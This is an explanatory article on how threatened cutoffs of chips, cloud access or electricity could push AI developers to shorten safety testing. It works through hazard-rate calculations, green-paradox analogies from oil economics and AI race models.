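# Threatened supply cutoffs, shortened deadlines and safety corner-cutting by AI developers

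## What a threatened cutoff is and how it could reach safety work

A cutoff happens when an AI developer loses access to an input it gets from outside, such as new AI chips, electricity or cloud computing. A threatened cutoff is one that the developer expects but that has not happened yet, whether or not anyone has named a date. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022 and has tightened the restrictions in steps, so Chinese developers have faced cutoffs, and expected more, for several years.

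A developer that expects to lose its supply may try to finish its model first, and one way to finish sooner is to test less. A measure meant to slow a dangerous project could then make it more dangerous for a while. Researchers have studied parts of this sequence, mostly outside AI, but no known study follows a developer from a threat to a skipped test.

### What a developer buys, and who could stop it

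Training and running a large AI model takes computing power, or compute. Compute comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres, and the chips depend on a long chain of suppliers, some of which have no competitor. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each layer of this supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squared market shares of the sellers. Ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000; US competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market scores 10,000. Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit, scores 8,100 because a single firm does about nine-tenths of the work. High-bandwidth memory, nearly all of it made by three firms, scores 4,174. Cloud computing, the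 business of renting out chips, scores only 1,410.

Most of these inputs make up a small share of the finished product's cost, so a price rise upstream hardly matters to an AI developer. Akimitsu concludes that the danger is losing an input altogether. The low score for cloud computing is a little misleading here. A developer that falls out with one cloud company can go to another, but a government with legal power over the chips themselves can cut the developer off from many cloud companies at once.

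Governments have the widest choice of tools. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists export limits on processors, chipmaking equipment and design software; control over cloud access; and sanctions on firms and their customers. States could also act as a group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, suggests that members could bar outsiders from renting their chips. Control over electricity lies mostly with grid operators and the officials who approve power lines and pipelines.

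### How fast each stoppage bites

A ban on new chips does not affect a developer's installed stock, the chips it already has running, which keep working after deliveries stop. Estimates of how long they last differ. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive puts the useful life of the chips and servers in the company's cloud business at five to six years, while Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* says technical analyses have converged on one to three years. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9 percent, which would leave about 95 of every 100 chips working after six months and 75 after three years. Sean Goedecke notes on his blog that Google claims to have eight-year-old chips in full use. Only the lowest estimate, one year, would matter much within the few months it takes to test a model.

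A company's installed chips lose value relative to the newer ones its rivals can buy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that each generation of top chips goes out of date within years or even months, so a company that cannot keep buying falls behind the leaders. A chip ban therefore gradually limits the company's ability to develop its next models.

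Loss of cloud access works differently, because the customer doesn't own the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that whoever possesses a chip can prevent others from using it; a crude way is to disconnect its network or power. Even leading developers commonly rent chips. OpenAI reportedly gets most of its compute through long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A long contract gives a customer some protection against a provider that finds a better customer, but much less against a government.

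A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 shows how such a cutoff can come about. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already providing significant compute to companies headquartered in China, or in other places the rule covers, have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule therefore puts pressure on data centre operators, who could lose access to future chips, and they pass that pressure on to their customers. Within days, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that Chinese firms had less advanced compute and that this would probably affect the training timelines of the company's next models, as ABC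 News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported. Lau described an effect on training and did not mention testing.

Electricity can be cut off even faster. Utility Dive reports that a Texas law requires data centres on the state's transmission grid to accept power cuts when the grid operator has to shed load. The law firm White & Case describes one site that must disconnect completely on instruction during a transmission emergency, with at least 60 minutes' warning "when practicable". According to Power Magazine, batteries can then run a data centre for a few minutes, and diesel generators for a day or up to 72 hours before they need more fuel. These Texas orders are temporary, but a lasting cutoff could use the same mechanism. If a whole site loses power during training, the developer can lose the model and have to start over, according to Uptime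 Institute's *AI Training Resiliency* (2025). Developers usually protect against this by saving checkpoints, which are snapshots of the partly trained model. They can resume training from a checkpoint if they have somewhere else to run it.

Losing power that a developer has not yet received is more like a chip ban. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that a New Mexico official rejected a gas pipeline for a 2.5-gigawatt campus planned by Oracle as part of its Stargate project with OpenAI. The rejection could contribute to a years-long delay, but it did not cut off any power already in use.

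### What safety work consists of

Safety work is everything a developer does to find or reduce the harm a model could cause. Which parts of it a cutoff could constrain depends on the resources each part needs.

Some safety work comes before training. Belfield describes a written risk assessment that argues the run is acceptably safe and sets out the expected capabilities, security arrangements and testing plans. Writing it takes staff but hardly any compute. Once a model exists, the developer runs evaluations, which test what it can do or tends to do. Automated evaluations use compute, and a developer with spare chips can finish them sooner by running many at once, though people still have to read the results. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, depends mostly on skilled people having enough time to come up with ideas. Fixes may require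 more training or new filters on the model's output, followed by another round of tests, so a fault found late can force the developer to repeat part of the process.

Outside review and staged release need calendar time above all. An independent tester has to get access, do the work and report, and giving the developer more chips does little to speed this up. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group of users, watches for problems, and then widens access. If the developer cuts the observation period from a month to a week, it sees only a week of use.

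A deadline and a chip shortage therefore threaten different kinds of safety work. A developer facing a deadline will have the most trouble fitting in outside review and staged release. One with plenty of time but a fixed number of chips will find it harder to spare the compute for large evaluations and retraining.

### The three links

The suspected path from threat to harm runs like this:

1. The threat shortens the developer's planning horizon, the period over which it expects to be able to carry on the project.
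2. The shorter horizon raises accepted risk, the probability of a serious failure that remains when the developer decides to go ahead.
3. The higher accepted risk shows up as safety work that the developer omits or shortens.

Each link can fail on its own. A threat shortens a developer's planning horizon only if the developer believes the threat and needs the input. When nobody has set a date, a hazard rate can express that belief as the chance per unit of time that the cutoff happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard of 5 percent a month, a project has about a 54 percent chance of getting through a year without a cutoff, and the average wait for the cutoff is 20 months. A developer with a large stock of installed chips might not change its plans even if a chip ban were that likely.

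A developer with little time before a cutoff may accept more risk because delay could do it more harm. Suppose it would normally keep testing until it put the chance of a serious failure at 1 percent. If another month of tests might mean losing the whole project, it may stop at 3 percent. The pressure to stop early should be stronger where a rival could finish first, as in race models (mathematical models in which rivals gain from finishing first and safety work slows them down). It should be weaker where the developer itself would bear the losses from a failure, or where an unfinished model keeps most of its value after the cutoff.

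Skipped tests are also an imperfect sign of accepted risk. Managers can run every planned evaluation, read a bad result and release the model anyway. They can also drop a test that duplicated another one and add no risk. Knowing that a developer tested for fewer weeks therefore gives only partial evidence about the last link, and no evidence about whether a threat was the cause.

### What else a developer might do

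Hurrying is one response among several, and most of the others are easier to document.

The obvious response to a threatened cutoff is to stockpile before it takes effect. This directly lengthens a developer's time horizon, at least until the stockpile goes out of date. A developer can also find another supplier or make a replacement. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* explains that substitution helps little at first because nobody can qualify a new supplier or production process quickly. It also warns that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers use the same factory.

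More efficient methods reduce the need for the input. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS of how China might respond to export controls, predicts that China will work on algorithms that need less compute and pool scattered chips so that at least one Chinese laboratory can train at the American scale. It also predicts secrecy, such as putting large clusters in places like aluminium smelters, where heavy electricity use would look normal. Secrecy could harm safety work with or without a deadline, because a developer that hides a project can hardly invite outside reviewers to inspect it.

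A government can use the threat of a cutoff as a bargaining tool. When the United States extended its export controls in 2025 to firms under majority Chinese ownership, China responded with sweeping limits on rare-earth exports, and the two sides then suspended both measures in a one-year truce. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, recounts this episode and adds that legal authority to restrict cloud access could give the government leverage even if it never used that authority. A developer that sees a threat as a bargaining move may wait for a deal instead of rushing.

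A conditional threat is one to cut supply only if the developer does, or fails to do, some stated thing. Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would apply this kind of condition to states. Only states that met agreed safeguards for advanced AI could import large quantities of top chips, and a state that complied later could be reconsidered. Under such terms, dropping the required safety work makes a cutoff more likely, so the threat discourages developers from dropping it, provided that somebody can check whether they have.

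Finally, a developer can cancel the project or build its products on someone else's model, in which case it no longer has model development to rush.

### A chip ban in six months

Take a developer that starts a four-month training run today on chips it already owns and plans three months of testing afterwards. It expects a ban on new chips at month 6. A large delivery for its next model is due at month 9. (The numbers are invented, though Belfield does note that the most capable systems take months to train.)

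| Step | Planned time | Effect of a chip ban at month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Months 0 to 4 | None; the run is over |
| Testing | Months 4 to 7 | None; the tests use installed chips |
| Release | From month 7 | The model can go out, but the developer cannot add chips as demand grows |
| Replacement of failed chips | Throughout | Stops at month 6, unless the developer holds spares |
| Delivery for the next model | Month 9 | Does not arrive |

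The ban takes effect in the middle of the testing period but does not disrupt the tests. The developer would gain almost nothing by cutting the last month of tests to release on the day of the ban, because it would still have the same chips at month 7. At the failure rate in Meta's study, it would lose fewer than one chip in a hundred by waiting. It does have good reason to speed up the delivery due at month 9, and doing so takes money and negotiation.

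This ban could affect the tests indirectly. An early release might bring in revenue or investors in time to pay for a last big order, which gives a developer a reason to shorten testing. Once the ban begins after month 6, testing and the next training run have to share a stock that no longer grows, so each hour of evaluation takes more away from training than it used to. A developer cannot escape this second pressure by finishing early.

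Now suppose the developer rents all its chips and expects to lose cloud access at month 6. It would have no machines for the last month of testing. To fit seven months of work into six, it could train for less time, test for two months instead of three, or begin some evaluations on checkpoints while training continues. It could also move the finished model to another cloud provider and complete the tests there. Sastry and colleagues observe that a single copy of a model can run on relatively little compute, so this may be the easiest option. If the cutoff covers every provider the developer could turn to, and starting tests early can't save a month, the developer has to shorten training or testing.

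## One developer's calculation when supply may end

A developer that knows the month of a cutoff can plan around it. More often, it only suspects that its supply may end at some point. Each further month of testing then makes the model safer but risks losing the chance to release it at all. How much testing would a sensible developer give up?

A small model, built as an illustration, shows the calculation for a single developer with no rivals. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted it to a real company.

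### When to stop testing

Suppose a developer has finished training and would face a probability p0 of serious failure if it released the model untested. Testing and fixing for t months lowers that probability to

p(t) = p0·e^(−kt)

where k is the rate at which testing removes risk. The early months remove the most, because the easy faults come out first. A successful release is worth V to the developer and a failed one costs it L, so releasing after t months is worth V − (V+L)·p(t) on average.

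Waiting has a price. The developer discounts later gains at a rate r and faces a constant monthly hazard rate λ. Assume for now that a cutoff before release destroys everything. The chance of getting through t months is e^(−λt), and the project's expected value today is

W(t) = e^(−(r+λ)t) · [V − (V+L)·p(t)]

The developer should stop when a little more testing gains exactly as much as it costs. The gain is the fall in expected losses from failure, k(V+L)p per month. The cost is a fraction δ = r+λ of the value of releasing now, or δ[V − (V+L)p]. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the accepted risk:

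p* = δV / ((V+L)(k+δ))

For example, let V = 1 and L = 4, so that a failure hurts the developer four times as much as a success helps it. Let k = 0.5 a month, which means that testing removes about 39 percent of the remaining risk each month. Let r = 0.02 a month and p0 = 0.20. An untested release then has an expected value of zero (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4), so the developer always has a reason to do some testing.

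| Hazard per month | Accepted risk | Months of testing | Chance that the cutoff comes before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 6.5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1.5% | 5.2 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 4.2 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 3.9% | 3.3 | 28% |
| 0.30 | 7.8% | 1.9 | 43% |

A cutoff hazard of 0.10 a month halves the testing and raises the accepted risk about fivefold. The threat prevents some failures, because in 28 percent of cases the cutoff comes before the developer releases anything. But the overall chance of a serious failure is still 2.8 percent, against 0.8 percent without the threat.

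The fivefold increase doesn't depend on V, L or p0, which cancel out. A developer that stood to lose ten times as much from a failure (L = 40) would test for 10.7 months without the threat and 7.5 months with it. The threat removes the same 3.2 months of testing, but the developer's accepted risk rises only from 0.09 to 0.47 percent. The discount rate matters more. With r = 0.05, the same threat removes only 1.9 months, because a developer that is already in a hurry has less testing time to cut.

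L includes only the losses that fall on the developer. If a failure would mostly hurt other people, the developer accepts more risk than those people would want even without a threat, and the threat multiplies that already higher risk.

### Hazard as extra discounting

In the formula for accepted risk, λ appears only in the sum r + λ, so the developer behaves like a more impatient one whose supply is secure.

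Economists have used this equivalence for decades. The standard starting point is Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), which weights the satisfaction from future consumption by the probability that the consumer will still be alive. If the chance of dying is the same every year, those weights shrink at a constant rate, exactly as they would for a consumer who was certain to live but cared less about the future.

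Forestry is a closer match to testing. A stand of trees gains value as it grows, but a fire may destroy it before the owner cuts it. Reed and Apaloo (2010), in *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing*, studied owners who thin their stands. An owner can add the fire hazard to the discount rate and then plan as though there were no fires, but only if the owner's choices, including thinning, do not affect the hazard. Thinning, however, is thought to raise the danger of fire for a while.

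The version closest to a supply threat concerns oil. In 1975 Ngo Van Long published an article on resource extraction under the threat of nationalisation, and *Public policies against global warming* (Sinn, 2008) gives a compact form of the argument. An owner can pump a barrel now and invest the profit at the interest rate i, or leave it in the ground and wait for a higher price. In equilibrium the two choices pay equally well, so the yearly price rise, as a share of the profit on a barrel, equals i. If the owner also faces a yearly chance π of expropriation, waiting has to pay i + π. For prices to rise that fast they must start lower, and they do because owners pump more at the outset.

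Sinn adds that expropriation is a loss to the owner but not to society, since the oil still exists under its next owner. The risk of expropriation therefore leads the owner to extract the oil faster for a reason that society doesn't share. Similarly, if a supply cutoff would hurt only the developer, the developer has a reason to hurry that the public doesn't share, even though the public would also bear the consequences of a failed release.

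### What the cutoff leaves behind

So far a cutoff has destroyed the whole value of the project. That assumption does most of the work.

Suppose instead that a cutoff destroys only a share ℓ of the value. Another month of testing then puts only that share at risk, and δ is at most r + λℓ. It can be lower because a developer that still has its model after the cutoff has the valuable option of testing further without the threat. With ℓ = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.10, δ is at most 0.07, so the developer tests for at least 4.2 months and accepts a risk of no more than 2.5 percent.

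*Rapacious Oil Exploration in face of Regime Switches* (van der Ploeg, 2017) extends Long's problem to partial confiscation. In its worked example, interest is 4 percent a year, the hazard is 10 percent a year and oil costs nothing to extract. An owner with secure rights pumps 8 percent of the remaining reserves each year. The threat of losing everything would raise that to 28 percent. A threatened 40 percent tax on revenue would raise it only to about 13 percent, an increase about a quarter as large.

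A ban on new chips does little to reduce the value of a finished model. If lost sales growth reduced this model's value by 5 percent, testing would last at least 6.1 months instead of 6.5, and with no loss in value it would not change. Losing every rented machine would be much closer to the total loss in the table, unless the developer could move the model elsewhere.

A developer has less reason to shorten testing if the cutoff would be temporary. Van der Ploeg similarly finds that an owner pumps more slowly if a later government might reverse the confiscation. Suppose a cutoff would freeze the developer's project for six months on average. At the 2 percent monthly discount rate, the delay reduces the project's value by about 11 percent, and testing lasts at least 5.7 months even with a hazard of 0.10.

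A developer can also lower ℓ itself, for example by keeping a copy of the model with a second cloud provider or setting aside chips for evaluations. Forest owners can similarly clear dead wood and brush so that a fire does less damage. Amacher, Malik and Haight (2005), in *Not Getting Burned*, simulated owners who could do this and found that a higher fire risk made them wait longer before cutting, the reverse of the usual result. That reversal does not occur in the developer's calculation, because protecting the project can at most restore the original 6.5 months. Still, a serious threat need not hurry the developer much if it has time to prepare. In forestry, Price (2011), in *When and to what extent do risk premia work?*, also treats threats that leave some salvage value separately from total loss.

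### Random dates and known dates

A hazard of 0.10 a month means an average wait of ten months before the cutoff. Unlike a developer facing that hazard, one that knew the cutoff would come at month 10 would test for the full 6.5 months and release with time to spare.

A known cutoff date affects testing only if it falls before the developer would have finished anyway. If the total loss comes at month 5, the developer tests until then and accepts a risk of 1.6 percent. Moving the loss to month 2 raises the accepted risk to 7.4 percent. In this example, a random cutoff is worse for testing than a known date even when the average wait is the same, because supply could end in any month, including the early ones.

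*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) draws the same distinction for a law that caps oil consumption from a future date. The law changes nothing if consumption would have fallen below the cap by then anyway; otherwise, producers sell the excess earlier. Van der Ploeg compares a breakthrough in renewable energy at a known date with one at a random date and the same average wait. Both speed up pumping before the breakthrough, but the random date speeds it up more.

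This does not always hold. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981) found in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty* that uncertainty about when a new technology will arrive usually speeds up the initial use of a small resource stock but slows the use of a large one.

Real threats often come with a date but no certainty that anything will happen on it. One example is the 90 days that the US rule of November 2026 gives some data centres to obtain a licence. Suppose the developer thinks that a total cutoff may come at the end of month 3. It can release just before then, with an accepted risk of 4.5 percent, or ignore the threat and test for 6.5 months. With the numbers used here, it ignores the threat if it puts the probability of a cutoff below about 13 percent. Above that, it cuts its testing by more than half. A modest change in its estimate could therefore greatly change how long it tests,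 and two developers that read the same announcement slightly differently might make opposite choices.

A developer's uncertainty about a threat can also fade as time passes. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the threat is a bluff and that the hazard is 0.20 a month. Its average estimate of the hazard starts at 0.10, but each month without a cutoff makes a bluff more likely. It tests for 3.9 months, compared with 3.3 for a developer that is certain the hazard is 0.10. By this logic, a government that repeatedly threatens a cutoff but never imposes one would gradually lose its ability to hurry developers.

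### The green paradox

Sinn used the economics of insecure ownership to criticize climate policy. Oil owners who expect governments to raise carbon taxes have a reason to sell their oil before the increase. A policy meant to slow global warming could then speed it up, an outcome Sinn called the green paradox.

The argument depends on how the tax changes over time. A constant tax on the owner's profits does not affect timing, because it takes the same share whenever the owner pumps. If the rate rises, waiting means paying more, so the expected increase acts like a higher discount rate. For a tax on the sale price, Sinn derives a threshold: owners speed up extraction if the tax rate grows faster than their discount rate multiplied by the share of extraction costs in the price. Sinn put that share at roughly 15 percent for crude oil in 2006. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the threshold is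 therefore only 0.75 percent a year, which a tax rate of 20 percent would exceed by rising above 20.15 percent the next year.

The green paradox is the same worry as the one about AI supply threats, in another setting, so the objections to it matter here. In *Global Warming and the Green Paradox*, van der Ploeg and Withagen (2015) distinguish a weak form, in which owners extract faster in the short run, from a strong form, in which total discounted damage over time also rises. The weak form can occur without the strong one, because when the remaining oil gets more expensive to extract, climate policy can leave more of it in the ground permanently, which may outweigh the early rush. They also report an estimate by Michielsen that the shift of emissions into the present caused by a future carbon tax on oil and coal is less than 3 percent.

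Another objection is that someone has to pay for exploration and equipment before any oil can be extracted. In van der Ploeg's model, the risk of confiscation leads owners to extract existing reserves faster but also to explore less, so there is less oil to extract. Sinn acknowledges that Bohn and Deacon's data on insecure ownership show that political risk can slow extraction for this reason.

The effect on investment may well be larger. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Coal phase-out* (2018) describes simulations in which investors begin to leave coal power ten years before carbon pricing starts. Emissions fall by 5 to 20 percent before the policy takes effect, even though some oil owners increase production. This result depends on investors believing the announcement. It reverses only if the carbon price comes very late and starts very low. Using company data, *The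 Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) attributes a 6.5 percent fall in investment by listed oil and gas companies between 2015 and 2019 to climate policies.

Some evidence does support the paradox. Norman and Schlenker compared daily oil futures prices with betting odds on the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which the US Congress considered in 2009 and 2010. Prices fell when the odds of passage rose, as expected if producers were bringing sales forward. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2 percent. Le Lann (2026), in *Climate policies and the extractive investments of oil and gas firms*, finds that the response depends on the policy and the firm. Companies with domestic oil and gas assets increased extractive investment as their governments strengthened renewable subsidies, while European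 companies cut it when governments moved to phase out fossil-fuel heating.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because owners can sell faster from existing wells while spending less on new ones. The developer's model has both effects too. On the scale where a success is worth 1, the project is worth 0.84 at the start of testing with no threat and 0.54 with a hazard of 0.10. If the developer still had to spend 0.6 to reach that point, it would go ahead if there were no threat but drop the project if there were one. If it had already spent the money, it would go ahead in both cases but test for half as long under the threat.

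The same threat can therefore deter a developer from starting a project but lead it to rush one that is nearly done. Safety work is most at risk when the threat comes after training, because the developer has already paid the costs and only the tests are left to shorten.

### Threats with conditions

All these calculations assume that the developer's actions don't affect the hazard. That assumption fails if the threat is conditional, and the result can then reverse.

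Suppose a supplier will look at the developer's tests at the moment of release. It is certain to cut off a developer that has done no testing, and its probability of doing so falls in proportion to the remaining risk, so that it equals p/p0. The cutoff would cost the developer 1, as much as a success is worth. With the earlier numbers, failure takes 5p off the expected value of release and the threatened cutoff takes off another 5p, which leaves 1 − 10p. The accepted risk becomes

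p* = rV / ((V + L + C/p0)(k + r))

where C is the cost of the cutoff. It falls from 0.8 to 0.4 percent, and testing lengthens from 6.5 to 7.9 months. The supplier has used the same weapon, loss of supply, and obtained more testing instead of less.

A developer may face both kinds of threat at once. If it also expects an unconditional total cutoff with a hazard of 0.10, it tests for 4.7 months. That is longer than the 3.3 months it would choose under the unconditional threat alone, but shorter than it would choose with no threat.

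The reversal depends on when the supplier can act. In this example, the supplier penalizes a developer for releasing without enough testing, but not while it is still testing. If the supplier could also cut the developer off during testing, say for not having finished yet, each month of testing would again carry a risk of losing supply. The developer would again have an incentive to finish early, even if that risk fell as results came in. A supplier that wants more testing therefore has to guarantee supply during the testing period.

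The developer must also believe that good tests will protect it. If it expects to lose its supply whatever it does, the condition does not affect its decision and only the ordinary hazard remains.

A further difficulty is that a developer that can influence its chance of a cutoff will spend effort on doing so. It can do this by testing, but also by lobbying the supplier or choosing tests that look thorough but are easy to pass. Rival factions behave similarly in van der Ploeg's model of wars over oil. They take labour away from productive work to fight, because fighting can change their chances of holding the oil. As long as both sides fight equally hard, their efforts cancel out, and the chance of losing power stays the same however hard they fight.

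## Race models: rivals, time to finish and accepted risk

The developer in these calculations has had no rivals. A rival gives it more reason to cut testing short, because another month spent on safety may lose it the prize even if its supply never fails. Economists and AI researchers have built race models to study that pressure. The models described here don't include a threatened cutoff, but they show how the risk developers accept depends on the number of rivals, the time each needs to finish and the resources each has, all of which a cutoff can change.

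### A race without a clock

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and some maximum µ. It then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

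A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s·e to it. But it also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

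Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
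| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Enmity and extra teams both raise the danger here. Knowledge raises it too, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. But extra teams can lower the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 10 and e = 1, two teams produce a disaster 1.3 percent of the time and five teams only 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak.

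Each team in this model chooses once and the result follows, with no passage of time, so the model can't represent a cutoff date. A lower µ could represent a chip shortage if the shortage reduced every team's capability but not the advantage of cutting corners. For two fully hostile teams with no information about capability, halving µ from 2 to 1 would raise the probability of disaster from zero to 50 percent. That would be the effect of a cutoff that had already happened, not of a threatened one.

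### A race counted in rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modeled a race that takes place over multiple rounds. The first of two developers to complete W steps wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together. They also divide a smaller market benefit b in every round. Each round, a safe developer pays a cost c and completes one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and completes s steps, with s above 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds instead of W.

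The unsafe developer loses all its gains with probability p_r if it skips safety in every round, and with half that probability if it skips safety in half of them. It may also lose a round's market benefit if somebody exposes it.

In Han and colleagues' model, a developer is always safe, is always unsafe, or starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. They simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to imitate the more successful ones rather than work out the best choice, and looked at which behaviour spread.

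Which behaviour does better depends on how many rounds of work, W, it takes to reach the prize. In the main example, the prize, B, is 10,000 and the market benefit, b, is 4. In the early regime, with W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the market benefit, and unsafe behaviour takes over unless the risk is high. In the late regime, with W = 1,000,000, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and hardly matters, so safe and copying developers do better over a much wider range of risks.

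Two thresholds describe the early regime. Leaving out the small sums b and c, a developer's average earnings per round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | B/2W | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | (1 − p_r)·sB/W | (1 − p_r)·sB/2W |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if B/2W > (1 − p_r)·sB/2W, which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s. Speed can make up for some risk because payoffs in the model are per round, so a pair that finishes in two-thirds of the time earns the prize at one and a half times the rate.

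The second threshold determines which behaviour spreads. Under this kind of imitation, the behaviour that earns more against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe tends to spread. The safe row adds up to B/2W and the unsafe row to (1 − p_r)·3sB/2W. The 3 appears because an unsafe developer takes both halves of the prize against a safe rival and one half against an unsafe rival. Safety therefore spreads only if p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

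For s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, the developers earn more if they all rush. Above 0.78, safety spreads without help. In between, they would all earn more by being safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway.

With p_r = 0.6 and W = 100, two safe developers earn 50 each per round. If one of them turns unsafe, it earns 60 and the other gets nothing. The other then turns unsafe as well, and each earns 30.

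At p_r = 0.7, a developer that rushes while its rival stays safe now earns 45, instead of the 50 it would earn by staying safe too, so two safe developers have no reason to switch. Unsafe behaviour still spreads, because a developer that stays safe while its rival rushes loses the whole prize.

The "collective interest" in this model covers only the developers, and people outside the race have no payoff. If the public counted, the range in which safety is preferable would start below 0.33. Han and colleagues also let a disaster hurt the safe rival, but in the early regime the thresholds did not change, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose.

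Adding developers widens the trap by raising the upper threshold while leaving the lower one unchanged. With N developers, the upper threshold becomes 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five developers and s = 1.5, unsafe behaviour spreads up to a risk of 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain somebody who rushes. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed developers in networks where a few compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour became markedly rarer. Placing them on a grid where everyone has the same number of rivals changed almost nothing.

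In the late regime, developers can instead be more careful than their joint earnings justify. With b = 4, c = 1 and no chance of exposure, this happens when the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5. The developers together would earn more by being unsafe at any risk below 0.5, but copying developers, who start safe, can compete with unsafe ones once the risk passes 0.25. Neither threshold depends on the speed gain s, because finishing sooner is worth very little when the prize is so remote.

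### What a cutoff does to the rounds

It is tempting to treat a threatened cutoff as a small W, which would move developers from the late regime into the early one. But W is the amount of work left before the prize, and a threat to cut off chips doesn't finish any of that work. A cutoff limits the number of rounds available. Han and colleagues did not include such a limit, so what follows is an inference from their model, and nobody has tested it. (Experimenters have had people play a version of the original race.)

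With W = 100 and s = 1.5, a developer that is always safe needs 100 rounds to finish, and one that is always unsafe needs 67. Both finish before a cutoff at round 120, only the unsafe developer finishes before a cutoff at round 80, and neither finishes before a cutoff at round 50.

A developer could also mix safe and unsafe rounds. Using only safe rounds, it would be 20 steps short at round 80. Each unsafe round gains an extra half step, so 40 unsafe rounds would close that gap. Half of its 80 rounds would then be unsafe, and the developer would accept half of p_r, because risk in this model grows in proportion to the share of unsafe rounds.

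| Cutoff after round | Unsafe rounds needed to finish | Share of p_r accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or later | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 20 | 22% |
| 80 | 40 | 50% |
| 70 | 60 | 86% |
| 50 | Cannot finish | – |

Accepted risk rises steeply as the cutoff moves closer, until the cutoff is so close that even rushing cannot win the prize and the risk serves no purpose. The dangerous cutoffs fall between W/s and W, a range that widens as safety work takes more time. If skipping safety saved a developer only a tenth of its time, the unsafe route would need 90 rounds, and with a cutoff at round 80 the developer could not win the prize with or without safety work.

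Rivals make this worse. Suppose two developers both expect a cutoff at round 80. If both stay safe, neither gets the prize and each earns about 1 per round from the market. If both are unsafe, each earns about 77 per round before allowing for risk. Being safe is better for them jointly only if p_r exceeds 99 percent, up from 33 percent previously. If they trusted each other, each might be unsafe in only half the rounds, but a developer that was unsafe in a few more would finish first and take the whole prize.

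A threat against one developer could also reduce safety work at another. If only one developer faces a cutoff at round 80, it has to hurry, and a rival with secure supply will hurry too if it copies that behaviour. A cutoff at round 50 could have the opposite effect, because the secure rival would have nobody left to beat and could take its 100 safe rounds, provided it was sure that the other developer was out of the race.

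If both developers lose the prize at round 50, only the market benefit remains, so the reasoning for the late regime applies. At a risk of 0.6, those conditions would favour safe and copying developers over unsafe ones in Han and colleagues' simulations. The prize in this model is all or nothing, but a real developer might release a weaker AI system just before the cutoff and would then have to decide how much testing to skip.

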